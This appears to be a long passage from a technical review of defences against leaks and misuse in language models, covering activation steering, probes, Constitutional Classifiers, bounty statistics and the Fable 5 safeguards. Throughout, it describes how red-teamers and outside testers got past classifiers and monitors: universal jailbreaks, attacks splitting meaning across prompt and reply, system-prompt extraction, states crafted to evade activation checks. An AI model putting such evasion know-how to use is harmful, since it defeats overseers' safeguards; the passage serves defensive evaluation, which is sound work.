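The distinction matters to an operator because an edit that works only by being large may damage the model's other abilities. In the successful case, accuracy on two medical tests and one general test changed by at most one point. In two cases that failed the controls, accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy in only these three cases, so the link between failing the controls and losing accuracy is suggestive.

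Their results do not overturn the leak rates in *PrivacyScalpel*. They suppressed one feature at a time in different models and did not try to extract the data, whereas Frikha and colleagues changed many features at once and counted actual disclosures. The small loss of accuracy in *PrivacyScalpel* is also evidence against a general breakdown of the model, but not against a narrower one. Lee and colleagues point out that a model that had merely become bad at writing anything in the form of an email address would produce the same figures. Frikha and colleagues did not compare their edits with random ones of equal size, which would be the obvious next experiment.

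A model may still have an ability after its use has been successfully suppressed. In June 2026, Cui and colleagues found that people with full access to a model could often recover behaviour that clamping had suppressed.

### Acting before any text exists

Suppression still has advantages over filters on finished text. It needs no second model to read the conversation, and it can add very little computation. Subtracting a prepared vector from a state of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 subtractions per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations to produce that token. Clamping takes more computation because the autoencoder has to run too. For a state of 4,096 numbers, Lee and colleagues' autoencoders had 32,768 features and therefore about 268 million weights, or 3% as many as the model.

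Accessing the activations is harder. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors of attempts to extract a system prompt. In their setup, two that used internal signals needed a separate, customised copy of the 8-billion-parameter model. An operator who wants to edit activations without a second copy has to modify the software that serves the original.

The other advantage of suppression is that it changes the model's state before the model chooses the token. If it works, no text has to be withdrawn, and the reply can stream without a pause. This would suit a short secret like "AX-7741", which an inline probe may catch a token too late.

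Zhang and colleagues tested such an edit on Llama-3.1-8B, with the system prompt as the secret. They split attack prompts by whether they had extracted at least half of the protected text, then computed a direction as the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the last prompt token. Because both groups were attacks, the direction should reflect whether the model is about to comply, not just whether the request looks hostile.

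Without steering, replies to attacks contained on average 53% of the protected text, counting words that appeared in the same order. Replies to harmless questions scored 18%, since any two English texts share some words. Steering away from the direction generally lowered the overlap, and steering towards the direction raised it. This is good evidence that the direction influences disclosure in this model, but the measure would miss a disguised or paraphrased leak.

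Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, tried to prevent leaks in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. An assistant may correctly decline to share someone's medical history in its answer but mention it in this reasoning. They again computed a direction from leaking and non-leaking examples, and edited the state once, at the last token of the prompt and the last layer. A language model judged 2,912 test cases for leaks in the reasoning and for the usefulness of the answers.

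| Model | Leaked before | Leaked after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% | 59.5% | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 0.758 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% | 5.3% | 0.106 | 0.109 |

Four out of five leaks remained in the two larger models. The smallest model leaked little, but its usefulness score suggests that it could hardly do the task. Batra and colleagues say usefulness fell by less than 5%, although Llama's fell by 6.3%.

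The edit may have done so little because it was made at the last layer. The computation at later positions does not use that layer's output. If the edit comes after the layer's own processing, as the formula suggests, it can directly change only the first token of the reasoning, and later tokens change only because the reasoning began differently. The researchers found the strongest signs of leakage several layers earlier, around layers 18 to 22 of 32 in Llama. An edit there would reach later tokens through attention, but strong signs of leakage at a layer do not guarantee that an edit will work there, as the emotion experiment with 28 layers showed.

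### When the same direction makes leaks worse

A single direction may not capture privacy rules that depend on who is asking. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) tested steering on CONFAIDE, a benchmark about when it is appropriate to share information. Adding a single privacy direction, learned from other examples, raised Llama-3.1's leak rate from 24.1% to 47.4% and Llama-2's from 23.7% to 58.5%. On a second benchmark, PrivaCI-Bench, stronger steering tripled Llama-3.1's leak rate to 64.7%.

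The paper's explanation is that the models were already partly following the relevant norms, and that a direction learned from one set of norms disrupted this in another setting. The paper's remedy was a separate direction for each part of a privacy norm. In the theory behind these benchmarks, the parts include the type of information and its recipient. Steering along these directions reduced leaks for most models on CONFAIDE and eliminated them on PrivaCI-Bench.

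Training the change into the weights did not solve the problem. On PrivaCI-Bench, one such method left Llama-2 with a leak rate of 65.3%, against 16.7% in the comparison condition. An error in the direction therefore matters more than how the operator applies the direction. A clinic should test an edit on its own rules about who may see what, because an edit that reduced leaks elsewhere could increase them there.

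### Decisions made only at the prompt

Some systems decide whether to intervene after the model reads the prompt but before it writes anything. The model's state at that point does not determine the reply's content, because each token the model samples affects the ones that follow.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's bot how refunds work. At the end of the prompt, the model may be set to give an ordinary explanation, and a check would correctly find nothing wrong. Four sentences later, the model could begin an example refund request and fill in "AX-7741" as the access token. A system that decides only once, at the prompt, will not intervene, however accurate its check, because the information needed to recognise this disclosure appears only during the reply. Frikha and colleagues' edit does not have this weakness because it acts at every token.

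Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much this matters. The study, released in June 2026, covered seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters and compared five arrangements:

- no defence
- constant steering towards refusal
- steering only when the state is unlike those of harmless prompts
- *AlphaSteer*
- steering triggered by a probe.

In November, Mitra added a notice that the experimental results were unsupported because of errors in the evaluation code. The study therefore provides no evidence about which of the five works best, or about how well Mitra's proposed remedy works. That remedy is a probe on the first tokens of the reply.

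Mitra maintains that a theoretical argument in the paper still holds because it does not rely on the experiments. The argument applies to any system that intervenes only when the state at one layer lies outside a region typical of harmless text. If an attacker can produce a state inside that region and still obtain the content, the system will not intervene. Checking again at every token does not help as long as the states stay inside the region.

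The argument is sound, but it mostly restates how such a system works. Operators need to know how easily attackers can produce those states in a real model, and only the paper's unsupported experiments addressed this. The argument does give a reason to combine a check on activations with one that uses different evidence, such as a filter on the text of the reply.

### The cost to everything else the model does

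Most studies of suppression measure its side effects with one or two tests of knowledge. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, a broader suite of 15 measures, and applies it to 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. Most of the methods change activations. The others include ordinary fine-tuning and simply prompting the model for the desired behaviour.

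Each method had to make replies express a given concept, and a language model scored the result from 0 to 2. The researchers averaged the damage over eleven other measures, including fluency, mathematics, resistance to harmful requests and social bias. They tested each method at several strengths so that the comparison would not depend on one setting.

Every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage. Stronger steering generally had more side effects. A few methods had beaten prompting on an older benchmark that tested only for fluency and relevance, but they lost this advantage when the researchers counted the other kinds of damage.

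Some figures for the smaller model, given as changes on the 0-to-2 scale, show the pattern. A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, learns how strongly to steer each token. The difference of averages is the simple method described earlier. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method and language | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
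| Prompting, English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompting, other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR, English | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| A-PSR, other languages | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Difference of averages, English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Difference of averages, other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The simple method was as effective in the other languages as in English, but it did about twice as much damage in those languages. An operator who had tested it only in English would have underestimated the harm to customers who use the other languages.

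These results apply only partly to protecting secrets. Yang and colleagues made models add a concept to their replies rather than keep one out, and no attacker was trying to undo the instruction. Prompting looks much weaker against an attacker, since rules against disclosure in a system prompt had failed by round 49 of the automated attack on Gemini. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that an activation edit strong enough to be reliable will probably make other replies worse. Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering, because its strength is adjustable and some methods can produce effects that prompting cannot.

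An operator would like to know in advance which other behaviours an edit will disturb. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using three models and 67 behaviours ranging from conciseness to the detection of harmful intent. They could reliably steer only 47 to 52 behaviours, depending on the model. For each of these, they generated replies at five steering strengths and had another model score every reply on all 67 behaviours.

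Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours were coupled, meaning that steering one significantly changed the other. A typical coupled behaviour moved by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas steering in random directions moved scores by about 0.007. One pattern, in which steering made the model either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects.

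The overlap between two directions, which the (0.6, 0.8) example suggests as a quick way to predict damage, was a poor predictor in the real models. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in coupling. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often are not. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

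Similarity fails partly because the layers after the edit transform it before it affects the text. Ong and colleagues therefore estimated that transformation from ordinary, unsteered replies, as a matrix W that carries a change from the layer of the edit to a later one. If v is the steering direction and r is the direction of a probe for another behaviour at the later layer, the forecast is

(Wv)·r.

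A positive result predicts more of that behaviour, and a negative one predicts less. The method predicted the correct sign for 68–78% of the side effects it ranked as largest, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It needed at most about 2,000 replies per model, while measuring the effects directly took about 128,000.

The forecasts were worse at identifying which effects would be large. Each behaviour's sensitivity to other edits predicted this better. Ong and colleagues also found that a small overlap with the model's refusal direction did not indicate that an edit would leave refusals intact. An operator who suppresses one kind of disclosure could therefore weaken the model's refusals of other harmful requests even when the overlap is small, and would have to test the edited model on those requests before releasing it.

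## Red-teaming and traffic measurements of a combined classifier and probe

Most of the probe experiments described so far used saved test cases or automated attackers. Anthropic has tested a probe against paid human attackers and on a month of customer traffic as part of Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al., January 2026), a system that blocks information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The system combines the probe with a text classifier, so the results are for the two combined.

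### Costs of the 2025 system

The original Constitutional Classifiers used two text classifiers and no probe. One classifier read the prompt, and the other read the reply as it streamed. When Anthropic sent 10,000 machine-written attack prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues also found that in 1.17% of the attacks, the user would have seen harmful information before the reply stopped.

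This protection added an estimated 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues calculated the cost from Anthropic's prices per token rather than measuring it on a running service. The refusal figure came from 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to 19 refusals, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. These classifiers screened only for chemical-weapons information. With rules covering all CBRN weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

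Chemists were much more likely than other users to be wrongly refused. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors.

The system that withstood months of human attack was a stricter prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, its 183 active attackers did not find a single strategy that drew answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions, and one of them found a universal jailbreak in the last two days. Anthropic points out that participants could check each answer with an automatic grader, which real attackers could not do, and that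 it did not update the classifiers during the week.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Further testing revealed attacks that worked because neither classifier read the whole exchange. A reply could look harmless by itself and still convey dangerous information to someone who knew the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem also depends on this possibility.

These attacks also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA's hardest subset correctly, but two of the attacks reduced this to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive wrong instructions. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could lower accuracy less.

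A single exchange classifier replaced the two classifiers and scored each reply together with the conversation so far. It needed no special training, because the existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. It used 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

### Passing on only suspicious exchanges

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small text classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger classifier that used roughly three times as much compute. If the small classifier uses 1 unit per exchange and the large one uses 3, then 100 exchanges take 100 + 10 × 3 = 130 units, compared with 300 if all of them went to the large classifier.

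The small classifier accounts for 77% of the 130 units, so replacing it with something much cheaper, such as a linear probe, saves the most. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, a probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token.

A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. When a probe is the first stage, the large classifier therefore uses almost all the compute. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, which at 3 units each comes to 16.5 units per 100 exchanges. That is nearly eight times less than 130, in line with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

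They also report that the cascade of two text classifiers used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier alone. The cascade itself accounts for less than half of that factor, and the rest comes from a newer model and more efficient software. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

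The probe is linear, like those described earlier, but it reads all the model's layers at once. Versions that read fewer layers missed more attacks. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the training in two ways.

One change smooths the scores so that a single odd token can't stop a reply, much as the ten-token average did in the earlier example. If z_t is the probe's raw score for token t, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, the smoothed score is the average over the latest 16 tokens:

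z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

In use, the software keeps a running average that gives older tokens gradually less weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

The other change deals with the labels. Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two replies might begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them later turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, because it appears once with each label.

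The softmax-weighted loss avoids this by giving more weight to positions where the probe's score is high:

w_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ e^(z̄_s), with the sum taken over all scored positions s.

The loss at each position follows the earlier formula for linear probes, and the total is the weighted sum. Suppose a short exchange has three scored positions, with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and +2. The weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995, which give these losses:

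| Label of the exchange | Plain average of the losses | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.72 | 2.12 |

In the harmful exchange, the probe detected the harm at the last position, and the weighted loss barely penalises its earlier low scores. In the harmless exchange, the +2 is a false alarm that could have cut off the reply, and the weighted loss is almost three times the plain average.

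Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 saved exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the small text classifier and almost as few as against the large one.

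The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, so the true rate of successful attacks may be higher. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The paper doesn't report how many more, a serious omission given the 2025 system's trouble with graduate-level chemistry.

### Combining the two scores

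In the final system, the probe scores every exchange during generation. If its score passes a threshold, the large text classifier scores the exchange as well, and the system combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose a student's chemistry question gets +2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, and the system blocks anything with a combined score above 0. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, so the student gets an answer that the probe alone would have blocked. If the classifier's score were −1, the combined score would be 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.65, and the system would block a reply that the classifier alone would have allowed.

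Combining scores helps most when the two detectors make different mistakes. If the random error in each score has a variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the combined error is

0.55² + 0.45² + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × ρ = 0.505 + 0.495ρ.

If harmful exchanges score on average two standard deviations above the threshold on both detectors, with normally distributed errors, each detector alone misses 2.3% of them. Together they miss 2.0% if ρ is 0.9 and 1.1% if ρ is 0.5.

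Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern on the saved attacks. The probe's scores were less correlated with the large classifier's scores than the small classifier's were, and pairing the probe with the large classifier stopped more attacks than any other pairing they tried. They chose the weights on the same data they used to judge the result, which usually makes a method look better than it is. The effect is probably small here, since equal weights did almost as well.

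It is less clear why the errors differ. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifier is based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The probe's advantage may come from reading activations or from the larger model's better understanding of the text. A text classifier based on Sonnet 4 would have separated these explanations, but the comparison did not include one.

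Anthropic also says that internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than a model's output. The paper contains no experiment that isolates this effect. Google's results give some reason to doubt the claim, since its probe missed twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

The cascade also limits how far the classifier can correct the probe. If an attack's probe score stays below the threshold for escalation, the exchange never reaches the classifier and the attack gets through. Setting a low threshold reduces this risk but sends more exchanges to the classifier.

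### A month of customer traffic

Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real exchanges without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. The combined score would have blocked 0.05% of the traffic, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The paper's own comparison gives a much smaller improvement:

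| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is about 32%. The final system also refused more than the exchange classifier or the cascade of text classifiers. These rates are only roughly comparable, because each comes from a system's first week in production, and the systems ran at different times and with different models.

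Sharma and colleagues' 0.38% is also a share of conversations, whereas the 0.05% is a share of queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. If every conversation had eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.4% of conversations would include at least one refusal. Refusals probably cluster in a few conversations, so the actual share would be lower, but the two rates still don't show how much the system improved.

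Anthropic calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attempts to get weapons information. If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, at most 100 of the 500 flags could be correct. People would have to review the flagged exchanges to find the true number, and the paper reports no such review. Finding missed attacks would be much harder, because they would be among the 999,500 exchanges that the system passed.

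A shadow deployment gives reliable figures for an operator's workload because it uses the real mix of languages, topics and conversation lengths, but it can't measure how users would respond to refusals. A researcher might rephrase the question or switch to another service, while an attacker might use each refusal to improve the next attempt.

### One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. Anthropic had offered up to $35,000 for a successful attack. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They recorded one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight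 questions at that level.

With so few events, chance can have a large effect on the rate. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and the expected number is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly k:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!.

A 95% range for λ leaves out values that would make the observed result very unlikely. At λ = 5.57, the chance of finding one vulnerability or none is e^(−5.57) × (1 + 5.57), or 2.5%. At λ = 0.025, the chance of finding at least one is also 2.5%. Finding a single vulnerability is therefore compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6. The table applies the same calculation to all four systems.

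| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The final system has the lowest observed rate, but its range overlaps the ranges of all the others. Ranges can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct comparison is more informative. If the final system were no better than the older pair, attackers would still have found at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time, allowing for the uncertainty in both rates. The same rate in a larger test, with three vulnerabilities in about 600,000 attempts, would have been much stronger evidence, because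 chance would produce a result that good only about 2% of the time.

The evidence is somewhat better for reading the prompt and reply together, which all three newer systems do. Attackers found 8 high-risk vulnerabilities across these systems in 993,000 attempts. If the systems were no better than the older pair, a result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time. The bounties provide almost no evidence on whether the probe made the system harder to defeat. At the rate for the cascade of text classifiers, attackers would have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The case for adding the probe therefore rests on the results from saved attacks and the eightfold reduction in compute.

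The absence of a universal jailbreak is similarly weak evidence of an improvement. Attackers found four attacks that got the older pair to answer all the target questions in at least half the detail. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 1.1 such attacks on average, and none about a third of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that the 30 hours was the longest minimum discovery time of any system. The minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises, so the quickest of 13 discoveries would probably be faster than a single discovery even if the systems were equally strong.

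The true uncertainty is probably wider than the ranges in the table. The attackers averaged one attempt every 32 seconds, so many attempts were probably small variations on the same idea rather than independent tests. For the two most recent systems, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

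### Attackers and traffic outside the tests

The cascade of two text classifiers shows that a bounty can miss serious weaknesses. In one version of the paper's abstract, Cunningham and colleagues presented the cascade as their production-grade defence. They reported that no attack in more than 560,000 queries had elicited answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. According to a footnote in the full paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

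The UK government's AI Security Institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. Safeguards can therefore become much harder to defeat without becoming secure. A bounty can measure how much effort its participants need, but someone with more skill, time or computing power may need much less.

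Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, criticised the 2025 bounty's focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that an attack that answers only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose that focus with non-experts in mind. In their simplified model, an attacker completes each step 95% of the time with an unprotected model and 77% of the time with the best results from the bounty. The chance of completing all ten independent steps therefore falls from 60% to 7%.

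That calculation doesn't apply to an expert who lacks only one step. The 2026 measure partly addresses Willison's objection because it counts attacks that get answers to six of the eight questions, but it still doesn't count an attack that reliably gets an answer to only one.

Anthropic accepts in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it may have to stop attackers more sophisticated than those its current tests can simulate. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it ran from April to September on its biological-weapons classifiers. The system could make the millions of attempts needed to measure such low rates, provided that it also finds the kinds of attack that skilled people find.

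More red-teaming attempts would not reveal traffic that never reaches the classifiers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. An operator can find such a gap by comparing its log of all the model's exchanges with its log of those the classifiers scored.

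## Blocking dangerous knowledge in a public service

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted organisations that defend critical software. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the same weights, plus safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Any large difference in what the two can do should therefore come from the safeguards.

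According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the cyber safeguards follow the design that Anthropic had tested in shadow mode on Sonnet 4.5 traffic. A probe screens all traffic, and a text classifier helps decide whether to block what the probe escalates. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected forbidden exchanges, added versions that imitate jailbreaks, and kept adding attacks generated by its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

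Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for the general public |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
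| Benign use | Debugging, patching known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Penetration testers attack a client's systems with permission, so their requests can be identical to a criminal's. Anthropic blocks both until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

This scheme doesn't cover secrets in a system prompt. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompts, and it publishes its own system prompts. If the shop built its bot on Fable 5 and left "AX-7741" in the prompt, the shop would still need its own filter.

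### Where a blocked request goes

Anthropic's apps automatically send a blocked request to the latest Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and display a notice naming the model that answered. The API, which other companies' software uses, returns a refusal by default, with a stated reason and category. Developers can build their own fallback or switch on Anthropic's, which records the change of model in the response. Fortune (2026) contrasted these notices with another restriction in Fable 5 that users could not see.

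This lets developers audit blocks by counting them in each category and noticing a sudden rise. But the category doesn't show which sentence caused a block, so a developer who thinks the block was a mistake may have to guess what to change.

A fallback to a weaker model prevents harm only if that model can't do the same thing. In June the gap in cyberattack ability was wide. Anthropic tested whether models could write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does, and published no separate cyber scores for it.

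That gap closes as the Opus models improve. By September, Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of trials on the same test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 still sends blocked cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't explain the choice, but a fallback to Opus 5 would have restored much of the capability that the block withheld, unless Opus 5's own safeguards had stopped the request.

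Falling back to a second model does not protect a secret in the prompt, because that model receives the same request, including "AX-7741", and can print the code just as easily.

### Red-teaming before the launch

Anthropic wrote a set of attack tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Most of the red-teaming used these tasks. The main results were:

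| Test | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two bypasses, each for one task; no universal jailbreak |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Bypass for single questions, then for parts of longer tasks |

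The public bounty used the same text classifier as Fable 5, but its probe read the activations of Opus 4.8. That probe was trained on the same data as Fable 5's but could still be stronger or weaker. The private bounty tested the real system with far fewer attempts. None of its 2,000 submissions bypassed the system, but if they were independent, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.15%, 75 times the rate in the public bounty. Anthropic also notes that participants had no API access for automated attacks and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

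Anthropic's own automated red-teamer could do both. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, with those models' default safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic adds that some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. The fall from 57% to 5% is the card's best evidence that the new safeguards are much harder to defeat than the old ones, but it may overstate the improvement because Anthropic had trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, and the test attacks may have resembled them.

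The UK AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious agent task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The Institute called these findings interim. It had adapted its methods to long agent tasks in a short testing period, and it warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

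Another outside partner asked single harmful questions, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The two results suggest that the safeguards stop published attacks, but that a skilled team can devise a new attack that works on single questions within hours. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand top red-teamers for several days, not indefinitely.

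### What a flag after 27 turns can stop

Anthropic also tested the classifiers on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has up to 300 turns to build an exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. The episodes were ten runs on each of 41 flaws, so the three misses could all involve the same flaw.

Turn 27 is fairly early, less than a tenth of the way through the budget, but Anthropic doesn't report how much of the exploit the model had built by then. The delay is also surprising, because the task was to build an exploit, which Fable 5's policy blocks. One possible reason is that training emphasized long tasks. The testing company 10a Labs attacked the safeguards for about 20 hours without success. It observed that the safeguards detected the wider pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared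 together.

A system that works this way can do very well on long tasks and much worse on short ones. Suppose a detector has the same chance of firing at every turn. If it takes 27 turns on average, that chance is 1/27, or 3.7%. The chance that it fires at some point in 300 turns is

1 − (26/27)^300,

which is more than 99.99%. In a conversation with only one turn, it fires 3.7% of the time.

Real detectors respond to content, so Fable 5's classifiers probably catch far more than 3.7% of harmful single questions. The failure of the 30 public jailbreaks supports this. But an operator can learn almost nothing about that rate from the 407 flagged episodes, and the UK Institute first got past the classifiers with single questions.

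One sentence is enough to disclose a password or a patient's diagnosis, so a flag 26 turns later can help an investigator but is too late to protect the secret. With weapons knowledge, a late flag can still stop a novice who needs many answers, but not an expert who needs only one answer.

A late flag also leaves the stronger model's completed steps in the conversation, which Opus 4.8 presumably receives in full when it takes over in the apps. If so, a test of Opus 4.8 starting from nothing would underestimate what a user can get from the two models together.

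### A disputed bypass and a 19-day suspension

Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. But Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said that the restriction "was bypassed within days".

A separate report had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of the report and, on 12 June, applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available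 again on 1 July.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. Fable 5 had done something the classifiers were supposed to block, but Anthropic considered this to be within the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. In a statement on access to the models, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

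This dispute is partly about what counts as a bypass. If every request that gets past the classifier counts, a wider safety margin creates more ways to fail, even though it makes serious failures less likely. Counting only dangerous outputs avoids this problem, but someone must then judge the danger, and here the developer judged its own product. There is some outside support, though it is reported by Anthropic, which says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

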